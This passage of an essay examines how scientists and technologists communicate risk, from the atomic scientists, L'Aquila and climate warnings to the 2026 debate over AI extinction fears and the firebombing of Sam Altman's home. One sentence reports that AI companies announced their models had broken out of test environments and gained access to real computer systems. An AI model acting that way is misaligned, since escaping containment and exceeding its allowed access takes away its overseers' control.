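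The atomic scientists' technical claims held up well. In *One World or None*, Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe estimated that another determined country could build a bomb in about five years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

The political results were mixed. The scientists lobbied against a bill that they thought would give the army too much power over atomic research, and in August 1946 President Truman signed a different one, which put a civilian commission in charge. The United States presented a plan for international control at the United Nations in June 1946, but the Soviet Union would not accept it, and the arms race went ahead.

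By 1951 Rabinowitch himself had doubts. He wrote that scientists had tried to frighten people into being rational and had frightened many into plain terror or hatred instead. The historian Paul Boyer went further in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985), arguing that the campaign helped prepare Americans emotionally for the Cold War. Someone who believed that one bomb could destroy New York, and that nothing could stop it, might want to share control of such weapons with the Soviet Union, but might just as easily want America to have more of them than anyone else.

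Boyer's argument is plausible but hard to test, because Soviet conduct in Eastern Europe would have turned many Americans against sharing control whatever Urey had written in Collier's. Still, it is striking that the scientists succeeded when they asked Congress to change a particular bill on a subject they knew from their own work. International control depended partly on Stalin, and articles in American magazines would not have frightened him.

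### The double ethical bind

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider gave the best-known description of this dilemma in a 1989 interview with Discover magazine. He said that scientists promise to tell the whole truth, including "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts". But they are also human beings who want to prevent a disaster, and to do that they need public support, which requires media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios," he said, and "make little mention of any doubts we might have". He said that no formula could solve this "double ethical bind" and that each scientist had to decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest".

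Schneider's next sentence was "I hope that means being both." Critics often leave it out, which makes the passage sound like permission to deceive. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon went further in the American Physical Society's newsletter. He attributed to Schneider the view that scientists should consider "stretching the truth". Schneider had not used those words, and he protested in the same newsletter.

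The missing sentence helps Schneider's case but doesn't fully clear him. The word "balance" suggests that a scientist can be a little dishonest in order to be more effective, and Schneider hoped to avoid that trade without saying how. His later advice was more practical. He recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. A climate scientist might say that people insure their houses against fire without expecting one. Schneider also wanted scientists to back up their short statements with longer articles and books that contain the caveats. These help only the people who read them, so the short statement still has to be true by itself.

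Schneider may also have overestimated how much scientists lose by being honest. In the experiments described earlier, giving a numerical range barely reduced trust in the people who gave it, and carefully worded press releases made the news as often as others did. But none of those studies tested whether a scientist who stated caveats could have got climate change onto the front pages in 1989.

### Experts who warn too little

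James Hansen, then head of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, thought climate scientists were making the opposite mistake. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), he criticised how experts had described the danger from melting ice sheets. That year the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The figures left out any future acceleration of the ice's flow into the sea, because nobody could model it well. The IPCC stated this in its report, but a reader who remembered only the numbers would have mistaken 59 centimetres for the worst case.

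Hansen recalled that a lawyer once asked him to name a glaciologist who agreed with him that the sea might rise by more than a metre this century. He could not name one on the spot, although he had sensed deep concern about the ice sheets in conversations and emails with experts. He explained this gap by the penalties scientists face. They worry more about "crying wolf" than about "fiddling while Rome burns" because a false alarm makes them look foolish quite soon, while they may not be criticised for decades if they fail to raise a true one.

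To show why steady melting was a poor assumption, he supposed that ice sheets would add one centimetre to sea level in the decade from 2005, and that this amount would double every decade. Over nine decades, the total is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 511 centimetres, or about five metres. The total depends heavily on the doubling time, and would be about 52 centimetres if the amount doubled every 20 years.

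Hansen's warning shows that an expert can be right that colleagues are too cautious and still overcorrect. In 2021 the IPCC put the likely sea-level rise by 2100 at up to about one metre if emissions are very high, and said it could not rule out nearly two. Hansen was therefore right that the 2007 range left out something important, but the panel's later figures are still far below his five metres.

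In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues compared past projections with what had happened since, and concluded that scientists had underestimated several important effects of warming. Between 1993 and 2006, for example, the sea rose by about 3.3 millimetres a year, whereas the IPCC's central projection had been under two. Brysse and colleagues argued that scientists prize restraint and scepticism so much that they distrust dramatic conclusions even when the evidence supports them, and demand more proof of them than of dull ones.

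The pattern was not universal, since projections of temperature itself had been fairly accurate. Comparing projections with outcomes also can't show why the projections were too low, since poor models of ice would have the same effect as excessive modesty. The projections came from joint assessments, whose many authors had to agree on the text. The finding is therefore weak evidence about a single researcher on a podcast, who needs nobody's agreement and may exaggerate even when an official panel understates.

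### False reassurance in L'Aquila

Over the winter of 2008–2009, hundreds of small tremors shook the area around L'Aquila, in central Italy. A laboratory technician named Giampaolo Giuliani alarmed residents with earthquake predictions based on radon gas, a method that seismologists considered unreliable. On March 31, the government's civil protection department held a meeting of experts in the city. In a phone call that police had tapped for another investigation, the department's head described the meeting as a media operation to calm people down.

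His deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, gave a television interview before the meeting that day. He said scientists had assured him there was no danger, because the tremors were releasing energy bit by bit. Seismologists reject this reasoning. The reporter asked whether everyone should have a glass of wine, and he agreed, recommending a Montepulciano. At the meeting, the experts said that a large earthquake was unlikely but that they could not rule one out.

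Six days later, in the early hours of April 6, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people. Many families in L'Aquila customarily slept outdoors after a strong tremor. Relatives testified that some of the victims had stayed in bed that night because of what the officials had said.

In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six of the experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The case was about whether they had assessed the risk carelessly and falsely reassured people, but foreign newspapers widely reported that Italy had convicted scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld that decision a year later.

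The experts' judgment that a large earthquake was unlikely was reasonable. According to an international commission that reviewed earthquake forecasting after the disaster, a swarm of tremors can raise the chance of a large earthquake a hundredfold or more and still leave it below 1%. But the public heard the reassuring version, and the experts did not correct it. They could have said, "A large earthquake this week is unlikely, but the chance is higher than usual. If you normally sleep outside after a tremor, keep doing so."

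That statement would probably have turned out to be a false alarm, and it would have cost people a few cold nights.

### Stating the danger plainly

Nate Soares thinks that people who worry about AI are too timid. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. A few months before the book came out, he argued in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that those who worry should say what they believe "loudly and often". He thinks listeners pick up on a speaker's embarrassment, so if someone mentions human extinction as though it were a shameful thing to believe, others will treat it that way.

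He describes a dinner with an elected official where he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. Their boldest remark was that future AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that a bigger worry was superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) wiping everyone out, and that this could begin within three years.

Soares's other example is SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety that the governor vetoed in 2024. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. A friend who helped write the bill concluded from the veto that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded the opposite, because politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance were talking about AI regulation as a matter of competition with China or of protecting big companies. In his view, they had never understood what the danger was supposed to be. He also thinks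 modest demands, such as annual reports, look suspicious because people who expected everyone to die would ask for more.

As MIRI's post admits, the veto fits both explanations and so supports neither. Soares's best evidence is the praise his book received before publication. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and the famous strangers the two men emailed rarely answered. People who endorse a book also aren't typical of those who hear its argument on the news. The friend found the endorsements impressive but pointed out that what worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

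One LessWrong commenter on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* agreed that speakers should not seem ashamed, but objected to presenting a belief as obvious when the audience does not find it so. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks they are stupid. They also lose an easy opening to ask, "Why do you think that?" The commenter tries to signal which claims are easier to accept, such as that AI is a huge deal, and which are harder, such as that an AI might want to take what belongs to us.

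Soares replied that he did not want anyone to fake certainty. He defines courage as naming the problem you actually worry about, which he thinks a person can do politely. Under that definition, it is courageous to tell people that AI is their "most likely cause of death" if you believe it, but not to talk about terrorists with bioweapons if your real fear is superintelligence.

Another commenter noticed that Soares's good examples are all "I" statements about what the speaker thinks, while his bad ones tell the listener what to think, as in "we can all agree". This may be the most useful observation in the discussion, because a sentence such as "I think this could kill everyone, and I'd like to explain why" is as blunt as Soares wants and leaves the listener free to disagree. It also meets the Singapore Statement's requirement that researchers distinguish personal views from professional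 comment.

His advice suits people with extreme views better than those with moderate ones. He considers it damaging to say that a disaster deserves attention even if it is very unlikely, because audiences have learned to ignore that argument, and he thinks few informed people believe the risk is so small. But some do, and an expert who puts the risk at 1% and considers that far too high cannot honestly put it more bluntly.

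### Why sound warnings often look wrong

In 2023, as hundreds of experts and executives were signing statements about the risk of extinction from AI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies global risks at Cambridge, worried that the campaign might have succeeded too early. He thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away. By 2028, people might be enjoying AI's benefits, living with some of its ordinary harms, and laughing at the panic of 2023. Politicians who had staked their reputations on the issue would then be embarrassed, and harder to persuade just as the real danger approached. He advised campaigners to say openly that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive and that it might well be decades away.

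Others replied that AI would be so impressive by then that no one would dismiss the earlier concern. So far they have been closer to the truth, since forecasters have moved their dates earlier, and by September 2026 several heads of AI companies were asking for a slowdown. But anyone who names a year can still run into Ó hÉigeartaigh's problem, even if the warning was sound.

Suppose experts warn of 20 independent disasters and correctly give each a 5% chance of happening. On average, one of the 20 will happen. But there is a 36% chance (0.95^20) that none will, and the public would then see the experts as wrong all 20 times, even though their probabilities were right.

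A long list of failed warnings is therefore weaker evidence of alarmism than it looks. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that events repeatedly refute dark predictions about technology, and offered the numbers 1984 and 2001 as reminders. Twenty failures in a row are certain from an alarmist whose warnings never come true and 36% likely from the calibrated experts above, so this record should raise a listener's odds that the source is an alarmist by a factor of only about 2.8. The experts' chance of such a run would fall below 5% only after 59 failures. Pinker has a better case against prophets who said that disaster was certain, because one failure refutes them.

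The sum is also valid only if the warnings are independent, and those about AI mostly aren't. If 20 researchers each give a 5% chance to the same catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that all 20 will look wrong.

A warning with a 5% chance of being right is worth acting on when the possible loss is more than 20 times the cost of the precaution, assuming the precaution works. If a precaution costs $1 million and prevents a loss of $100 million, acting on 20 such warnings costs $20 million and saves $100 million on average. Most of the precautions will seem wasted afterwards, but they will still have been worth taking. If the loss were $10 million, the same policy would cost twice what it saved.

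That harm includes the measures that frightened governments take. Pinker argues that panic over threats such as suitcase nuclear bombs pushed American security agencies into collecting phone records, which he considers ineffective. The harm also includes people ignoring the next warning. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings were false alarms, even after allowing for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12–29% more deaths. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings at the time were false alarms.

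Careful wording may reduce the damage done by false alarms. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) had participants use overnight forecasts to decide whether to salt roads. A high rate of false alarms made people trust the advice less and make worse decisions, but the effect was modest. Telling them the probability of freezing helped more than reducing the number of false alarms. The result may not fully apply to warnings about extinction, which people can't learn about from repeated experience as they can with icy roads.

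A technologist who believes the risk is 5% could say: "This probably won't happen. I put the chance at about 5% by 2036. I'm asking for safety tests that would delay new models by a few months, which I think is a short delay given the risk. If the systems still can't do these three things by 2030, I'll lower my estimate." If it hadn't happened by 2037, nobody could fairly call that speaker a false prophet. The statement would attract less attention than a prediction of doom, but more people would listen to later speakers.

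A warning can also look wrong because people acted on it. Before January 2000, companies and governments spent heavily on repairing older programs that were going to misread the date, and very little went wrong. People still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the experts had exaggerated the danger. Experts who ask for a precaution should say beforehand what they expect to see if it works.

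### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and said both companies were "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added that this was not a "marketing stunt". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

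Coxon's specific claims were more measured than the slogan. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate under the pressure of competition, not fake. Coxon also said that researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop. He told CBS News that today's AI is safe for people to use, according to *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him, gave his estimate of the risk, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan" for making superintelligence safe.

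Within a week the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a slowdown. Martindale (2026) reports in *AI leaders clash over safety fears* that President Trump, the Chinese authorities and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed the fears. Much of the argument that followed was about why people in the industry say such things.

### The charge that doom sells AI

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) that the warnings help to sell the product, whether or not anyone intends them to. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors who pay a very high price want a very powerful product. A technology that could end civilisation, he writes, "can surely handle some work emails". He thinks the risks may be real, and he does not accuse Coxon of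 lying.

Outside critics can help a company in the same way. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's promotional claims and turns them into fears. For example, a critic who says that Facebook's advertising can control people's minds is repeating what Facebook would like advertisers to believe. *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* recounts that the writer Cory Doctorow has made this point about Mark Zuckerberg's "mind-control ray". Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied Vinsel's idea to AI.

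Vinsel's term is a useful reminder to check an advertised claim before worrying about it, but it does not apply when the claim is true. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. Someone who worries about that is responding to an incident, though the companies themselves supplied the account of it.

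Philip Ball, a science writer, is more concerned about who gets to speak. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball, 2026), he finds it odd that a junior researcher's resignation caused such a panic. He is also dismayed that so few journalists asked what qualified the researcher or Hubinger to predict the end of humanity. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied only, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks the industry has set the terms of the debate by presenting its engineers as geniuses who make things nobody else can understand.

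He is right about the interviews. Coxon worked on training models, so he could report how fast they were improving and how his employers weighed safety against speed. Whether a superintelligent system would want to kill people, and whether governments could stop it, are what Ballantyne would call hybridized questions. A presenter could have asked Coxon which parts of his fear came from what he had seen at work.

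Ball's broader claim is weaker. The subtitle of his article describes the threat to humanity as a story that the AI industry imposed, but he also says that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom was selling AI, were spreading it years ago.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, collected the evidence against the sales theory in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He is not a neutral party, since he helped write *AI 2027*, but most of his evidence is easy to check:

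- Researchers outside the companies are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 people who had presented papers at AI conferences, most of them academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.
- Some company leaders held these views before they had anything to sell. Anthropic's Dario Amodei took part in a long recorded debate about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry.
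- People have given up money to issue warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

The survey is a little less decisive than it sounds, because worried researchers may have been more willing to answer, and a respondent who feared that people would lose power did not necessarily expect them to die. Alexander also counts Hinton among the experts with no tie to a major AI company, though Hinton had worked at Google for a decade. Still, the evidence makes it very hard to believe that executives invented the fear to raise their share price.

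But it does not answer Serazio, because he never said that they invented it. A sincere belief can sell a product as well as an insincere one. Testing his theory would require finding out whether customers and investors pay more after hearing that AI might kill them. His own research gives some reason to doubt that theory. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. In their own advertising, companies apparently prefer to show everyday uses of AI, such as organising a book club, rather than its dangers.

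Another version of the charge is that warnings lead to rules only the largest companies can afford to follow. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and putting it in fewer hands. This charge, too, could be true even if every speaker is sincere. It is an objection to particular policies, and lawmakers can examine it by asking what a proposed rule would cost a small company.

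### A speaker's motive and the truth of the claim

The people who dismiss the danger also have interests. Huang sells chips that would go unsold in a slowdown. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups have been promoting many of the attacks on people who warn about AI, but concedes that well-funded groups are promoting the warnings too. Rejecting every claim from an interested party would exclude almost everyone.

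In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (Karpf, 2026), the political scientist David Karpf accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, but denies that this is a reason to believe them. People who work and socialise together can sincerely share the same mistake.

An insider's motive affects how much their warning should count as evidence. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a technology is seriously dangerous, and then an insider warns about it. If insiders would warn 80% of the time when the danger is real and 20% of the time when it isn't, the warning should raise the listener's estimate to about 31%. If they would warn 80% of the time in either case, because warnings are good for business, the estimate should stay at 10%.

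A warning from someone who profits from it may be worthless as testimony, but it isn't evidence of safety. Critics who object that "they would say that anyway" can't conclude from this alone that there is nothing to worry about. Likewise, Huang's interest in selling chips makes his reassurance less informative without making it false.

Coxon's case is stronger than the 80–80 example because he left the industry and, according to Alexander, probably gave up shares worth millions. That makes it more likely that he honestly reported what he saw and what his colleagues believed. But the claim that AI will kill everyone rests on arguments and tests that other people can examine without knowing anything about Coxon.

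### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics also say that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions, false information and lost jobs. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, and others read about its present harms or its benefits. Everyone then said how worried they were about various dangers.

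Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the bigger concern in every group. At least in the short run, then, worrying more about one danger does not seem to make people worry less about another.

The experiments address only part of the criticism. Participants read a few headlines and replied at once, whereas the public has been hearing about extinction for years. More importantly, newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time, even if individuals can worry about several risks at once. If a legislature devotes its only AI hearing of the year to superintelligence, it has no hearing left for biased hiring software, whatever its voters are worried about. To find out how often that happens, researchers would need to count hearings, bills and articles over several years.

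## How experts' tone affects public attitudes, and who answers for it

People who argue about bold promises and warnings usually assume that the public picks up the experts' mood. If it doesn't, technologists have less to answer for than either their critics or their admirers think. Much of the research measures what prominent people say, or how far their opinions differ from everyone else's, which doesn't show that they have changed how anyone feels.

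### Whether technologists lead attitudes

In an earlier version of their study of 400 prominent voices on X, Landowska, Skórski and Rajda (2024, *Mapping the Technological Future*) analysed about 1.5 million tweets from January 2021 to March 2023. Software scored each tweet for emotions such as anticipation, trust and fear. The researchers defined hope as anticipation plus trust, and anxiety as anticipation plus fear. Across 100 topics, the median score was 0.63 for hope and 0.58 for anxiety.

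Anticipation counts towards both scores, so the comparison depends on whether the software detected more trust or more fear. A topic can also score high on both, as manufacturing did. More than two-thirds of the tweets were neutral, and some topics, such as thank-you messages and the war in Ukraine, had little to do with technology.

Landowska and colleagues describe these accounts' "profound influence" on the discussion, but they left out replies and did not study the audience. The ten most active accounts wrote 13% of the tweets, or about 23 a day each, but this doesn't show that they persuaded anyone. The data also end two months before the one-sentence statement on extinction, so they provide little evidence of how prominent people have talked since.

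The American public is less optimistic about AI than experts are, so it is not simply copying their attitudes. The Pew Research Center's 2025 report compared more than 5,000 American adults with more than 1,000 experts who had published on AI. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, found a similar gap in a mostly European sample of 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public. Among the public, 83% thought AI's current effect on society was negative, compared with 46% of practitioners. The two groups were closer on its longer-term effect, which 77% of the public and 51% of practitioners thought would be negative.

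The exact percentages deserve little weight because Loakman and Lin recruited people through university email lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, and 30% of their "public" worked in technology. American voters seem less hostile. *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* (Nolan, 2026) cites an NBC News poll from March 2026 in which 46% viewed AI negatively and 26% positively.

Surveys that compare experts with the public cannot show what the public would think if the experts had kept quiet. Company leaders have talked about dangers as well as benefits, and people may have believed them about the dangers. The gap between expert and public opinion is good evidence only against the idea that experts' optimism spreads by itself.

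Changes in tone over time can also mislead. Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, studied 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT from the two months after its November 2022 launch. The tweets grew more critical, mainly because sceptics joined the conversation rather than because early enthusiasts changed their minds.

Suppose 100 people discuss a product in its first week, and 70 of them like it. In the second week another 100 join, and 40 of those like it. Approval drops from 70% to 55%, although nobody has changed their mind. If a famous scientist had issued a warning between the two weeks, observers would probably attribute the drop to the warning.

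Rauchfleisch and colleagues also found that people in programming and mathematics tended to join early and speak well of ChatGPT, while people who wrote for a living joined later and were more sceptical. This suggests that people judged it partly by what it might do to their own work. They could also try it themselves, whereas medical students in 2016 had no way to test Hinton's claim. Technologists probably have less influence on how people feel about a product they use every day than about one they have only heard of.

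News coverage may have more influence than individual experts. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,773 news articles, press releases, videos and Reddit posts about the use of language models in health. The tone was generally positive and became more so between 2022 and 2024. Few items explained the risks thoroughly. The paper cites earlier evidence that attitudes to new technologies can mirror the news media's stance. But journalists may be following their readers, and the study did not measure the coverage's effect on attitudes.

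Experiments that randomly assign what people read can show whether the reading changed their attitudes or whether the readers already differed. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, at least for a few minutes. However, those headlines differed from the others in subject as well as tone, and reading a headline is different from hearing an expert sound afraid.

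To test attitudinal leadership directly, experimenters would give all participants the same facts about a technology and vary only the tone (hopeful, neutral or alarmed) and the speaker. They would then ask participants how they felt and what they knew, immediately and again a month later. If an AI researcher's alarm changed participants' feelings more than a stranger's did, while their knowledge stayed the same, the AI researcher would be leading attitudes in the sense used here.

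### True statements that change behaviour

Experts can also influence people without emotional language, by telling them what other people do. Peters (2023), in *Science Communication and the Problematic Impact of Descriptive Norms*, starts from the finding that many people tend to conform to what they think is common. Psychologists call a perception of what people commonly do, think or feel a descriptive norm, as distinct from a prescriptive norm, which concerns what people should do.

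In one experiment, Californian households that learned they used more electricity than their neighbours cut back, but those that learned they used less increased their use. In another, people who read that the vast majority of others hold stereotypes then stereotyped more themselves. Peters also cites a review of 297 studies, which found that descriptive norms directly influence behaviour, so the argument has support beyond these two experiments.

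A scientist who accurately reports that few people vote may therefore discourage some listeners from voting. Peters thinks the problem affects a wide range of ordinary claims that imply a bad habit is normal, such as "90% of people are biased against women" or "Americans eat too much processed meat".

He derives the duty from two premises. Scientists must avoid causing harm they can reasonably foresee, and psychologists have known about this kind of conformity for about 30 years, so social scientists ought to know about it even if some don't. He concludes that scientists should assess whether a public statement is likely to encourage the bad behaviour it describes, and consider ways to reduce that risk. He calls this "communicative risk anticipation", and it does not require scientists to keep quiet.

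He proposes that scientists say exactly which people a claim is about and claim no more than the evidence supports. "Men resist green behaviour as unmanly", for example, might become a claim about many men aged 20 to 40 in Western societies, if that is what the research found. Scientists may still generalise when they have a stronger reason to, such as protecting people's wellbeing or having only a few seconds on television.

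The same rule would help with claims about technology. A student who read the headline "Medical students are abandoning radiology because of AI" would think her classmates were leaving, which would give her a reason to leave too. The São Paulo survey supports a much narrower claim, that 11 of the 26 students who had considered radiology had dropped the idea because of AI.

One objection is that exact wording won't help when most people really behave badly, because "70% of people" conveys a norm as clearly as "people" does. Peters accepts this, and also accepts that the public sometimes needs the information. A report that Britons were unusually reluctant to wear face masks during the pandemic might have discouraged mask-wearing, but it might also have shown the government that masks needed to be compulsory. Nobody had tested whether the ten real statements he discusses have the effects he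 fears.

These are good reasons not to turn the duty into a ban. The rewording is still worth doing, because it takes little effort and scientists should be that accurate anyway.

Peters's argument covers claims about people, including how they are reacting to AI, but not forecasts that AI will cause human extinction. In April 2026, Fortune announced in a headline that anti-AI sentiment was "starting to turn violent", based on a few incidents. In some of the experiments Peters cites, people conformed even in corruption and readiness to steal, so journalists and experts have some reason to describe such incidents individually instead of as a trend.

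### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, setting a gate on fire. Authorities allege that the same man went to OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour later and threatened to burn it down (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas.

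*Suspect in attack on Sam Altman's home faces arson, attempted murder charges* (Local News Matters, 2026) reports that officers found kerosene, a lighter and a document titled "Your Last Warning". According to the authorities, Moreno-Gama apparently wrote the document, which called for killing the heads of AI companies and their investors and listed names and addresses. The federal complaint also quotes him on "our impending extinction".

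Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and also faces federal charges. His lawyer says he had acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). In July a judge scheduled his preliminary hearing for August 19. The defence had earlier said prosecutors had inflated a vandalism case into attempted murder, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026).

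It is not clear whether the attacker acted alone. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout.

Two other incidents became part of the same story. Two days after the firebombing, someone fired a gun near Altman's home. Police arrested two people and later released them, and OpenAI said the shooting was unrelated. Some days before the firebombing, somebody had fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who supported a data centre, and left a note reading "no data centers". The authorities have linked only the firebombing to fear of extinction.

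### The dispute over whose words were to blame

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, blamed people he called doomers for their "very, very negative and dark view of humanity". He said that spreading such ideas has consequences, according to Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire*. *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (Wright, 2026) collects similar charges. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the attack "the logical outcome" of the title of Soares and Yudkowsky's book. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against AI alarmism, read the suspect's Discord posts and saw "a long radicalization process" shaped by talk of existential risk.

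Weiss-Blatt's charge is the best supported because it concerns this man specifically. His posts may show which ideas he had absorbed, but not what he would have done without them. If he was psychotic, fear of AI may have become the focus of his illness without causing the violence.

Krishnan's charge rests on faulty logic. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* implies that stopping one company is useless, because another could build the same thing. A reader who believes the title has reason to want a law binding every company, but no reason to attack one chief executive.

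Others replied that the anger had many sources. Nolan lists job losses, the environmental cost of data centres, military uses of AI, and lawsuits that blame chatbots for deaths. She cites a Gallup poll in which the share of young people excited about AI fell from 36% to 22% in a year, while the share angry about it rose from 22% to 31%. These grievances help explain why AI is unpopular, but they explain this attack less well, because the writing the authorities quoted was about extinction.

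A more awkward reply for OpenAI is that AI companies had spread the same fears. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, a column whose writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, quotes a 2015 blog post in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Altman also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Lehane could still be right about the effects of such talk, but if frightening statements are dangerous, so are Altman's, and perhaps more so, because people assume he knows what his company is building.

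Altman published his own response within hours. He called a recent New Yorker investigation of his conduct "incendiary" and wondered whether the attack showed "the power of words and narratives". He also wrote that fear of AI "is justified" and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Platformer asks what de-escalating could mean while heads of AI companies still expect enormously powerful machines within a few years.

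The New Yorker article differed in kind from the warnings that Lehane attacked, because it examined whether Altman, a powerful man, tells the truth. According to the authorities, the suspect's writings were about AI, not Altman's honesty. A rule against publishing anything that might anger an unstable reader would protect every executive from scrutiny.

Wright distinguishes causing something from being to blame for it. He thinks speakers are not morally responsible when their words provoke acts they neither support nor meant to encourage. But knowing which kinds of speech make violence more likely would let conscientious people change how they put things. He suspects that people also become desperate when ordinary politics seems closed to them, and cites the $50 million that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, donated to a political fund that fights AI regulation. Platformer similarly argues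 that people who believe they can restrain AI companies by voting are much less likely to turn to violence. Both claims are plausible, but neither writer has evidence that they apply to this suspect.

Wright's rule is too generous if it extends to every kind of harm, because good intentions do not excuse a speaker who should have foreseen the harm. Italy's highest court upheld De Bernardinis's conviction for reassuring people in L'Aquila, even though he did not mean for anyone to stay indoors and die.

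### A test of responsibility

Four questions follow from these arguments:

1. *Could the speaker have foreseen the harm?* Peters limits the duty to harm that scientists can reasonably foresee, which depends partly on the size of the audience. Suppose a warning moves one listener in 50 million to violence. Someone addressing 500 people at a conference can ignore that possibility, but someone whose posts reach 100 million, as Jacob Coxon's did, should expect about two such listeners.
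2. *Did the speaker believe the claim and have good evidence for it?* Sincerity alone is not enough, because a sincere speaker can still be careless.
3. *Did the speaker reject violence and point to something lawful that people could do?* A frightened listener who hears only that disaster is coming has to work out the response alone.
4. *Would silence have cost more?* If the danger is real, people who never hear about it cannot prepare. The speaker should also consider whether a more careful statement would have done the same good with less harm.

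A speaker who does well on all four has met their duty, and the blame for any violence belongs to the person who commits it. A speaker who does badly on the second has misled people, even if nobody gets hurt.

In 2015 Altman also said that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world". He added that there would be great companies in the meantime, according to Gizmodo. He could hardly have foreseen a firebomb then. His blog post from the same year suggests that he was sincerely worried, but in this remark he gave no reasons and hedged so much that nobody could tell how likely he thought the disaster was. He also didn't say what listeners could do about it. Silence about the danger might have done harm, but this remark did little to reduce the danger, so he would have lost nothing by waiting until he could explain himself.

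The same remark would be worse today, because since April 2026 anyone who runs an AI company has known that a frightened person might attack somebody. Altman could now say, "I think AI could kill everyone, and here is why. I want governments to require safety tests before any company, including mine, trains a stronger system. Nobody should threaten or hurt the people who work on it."

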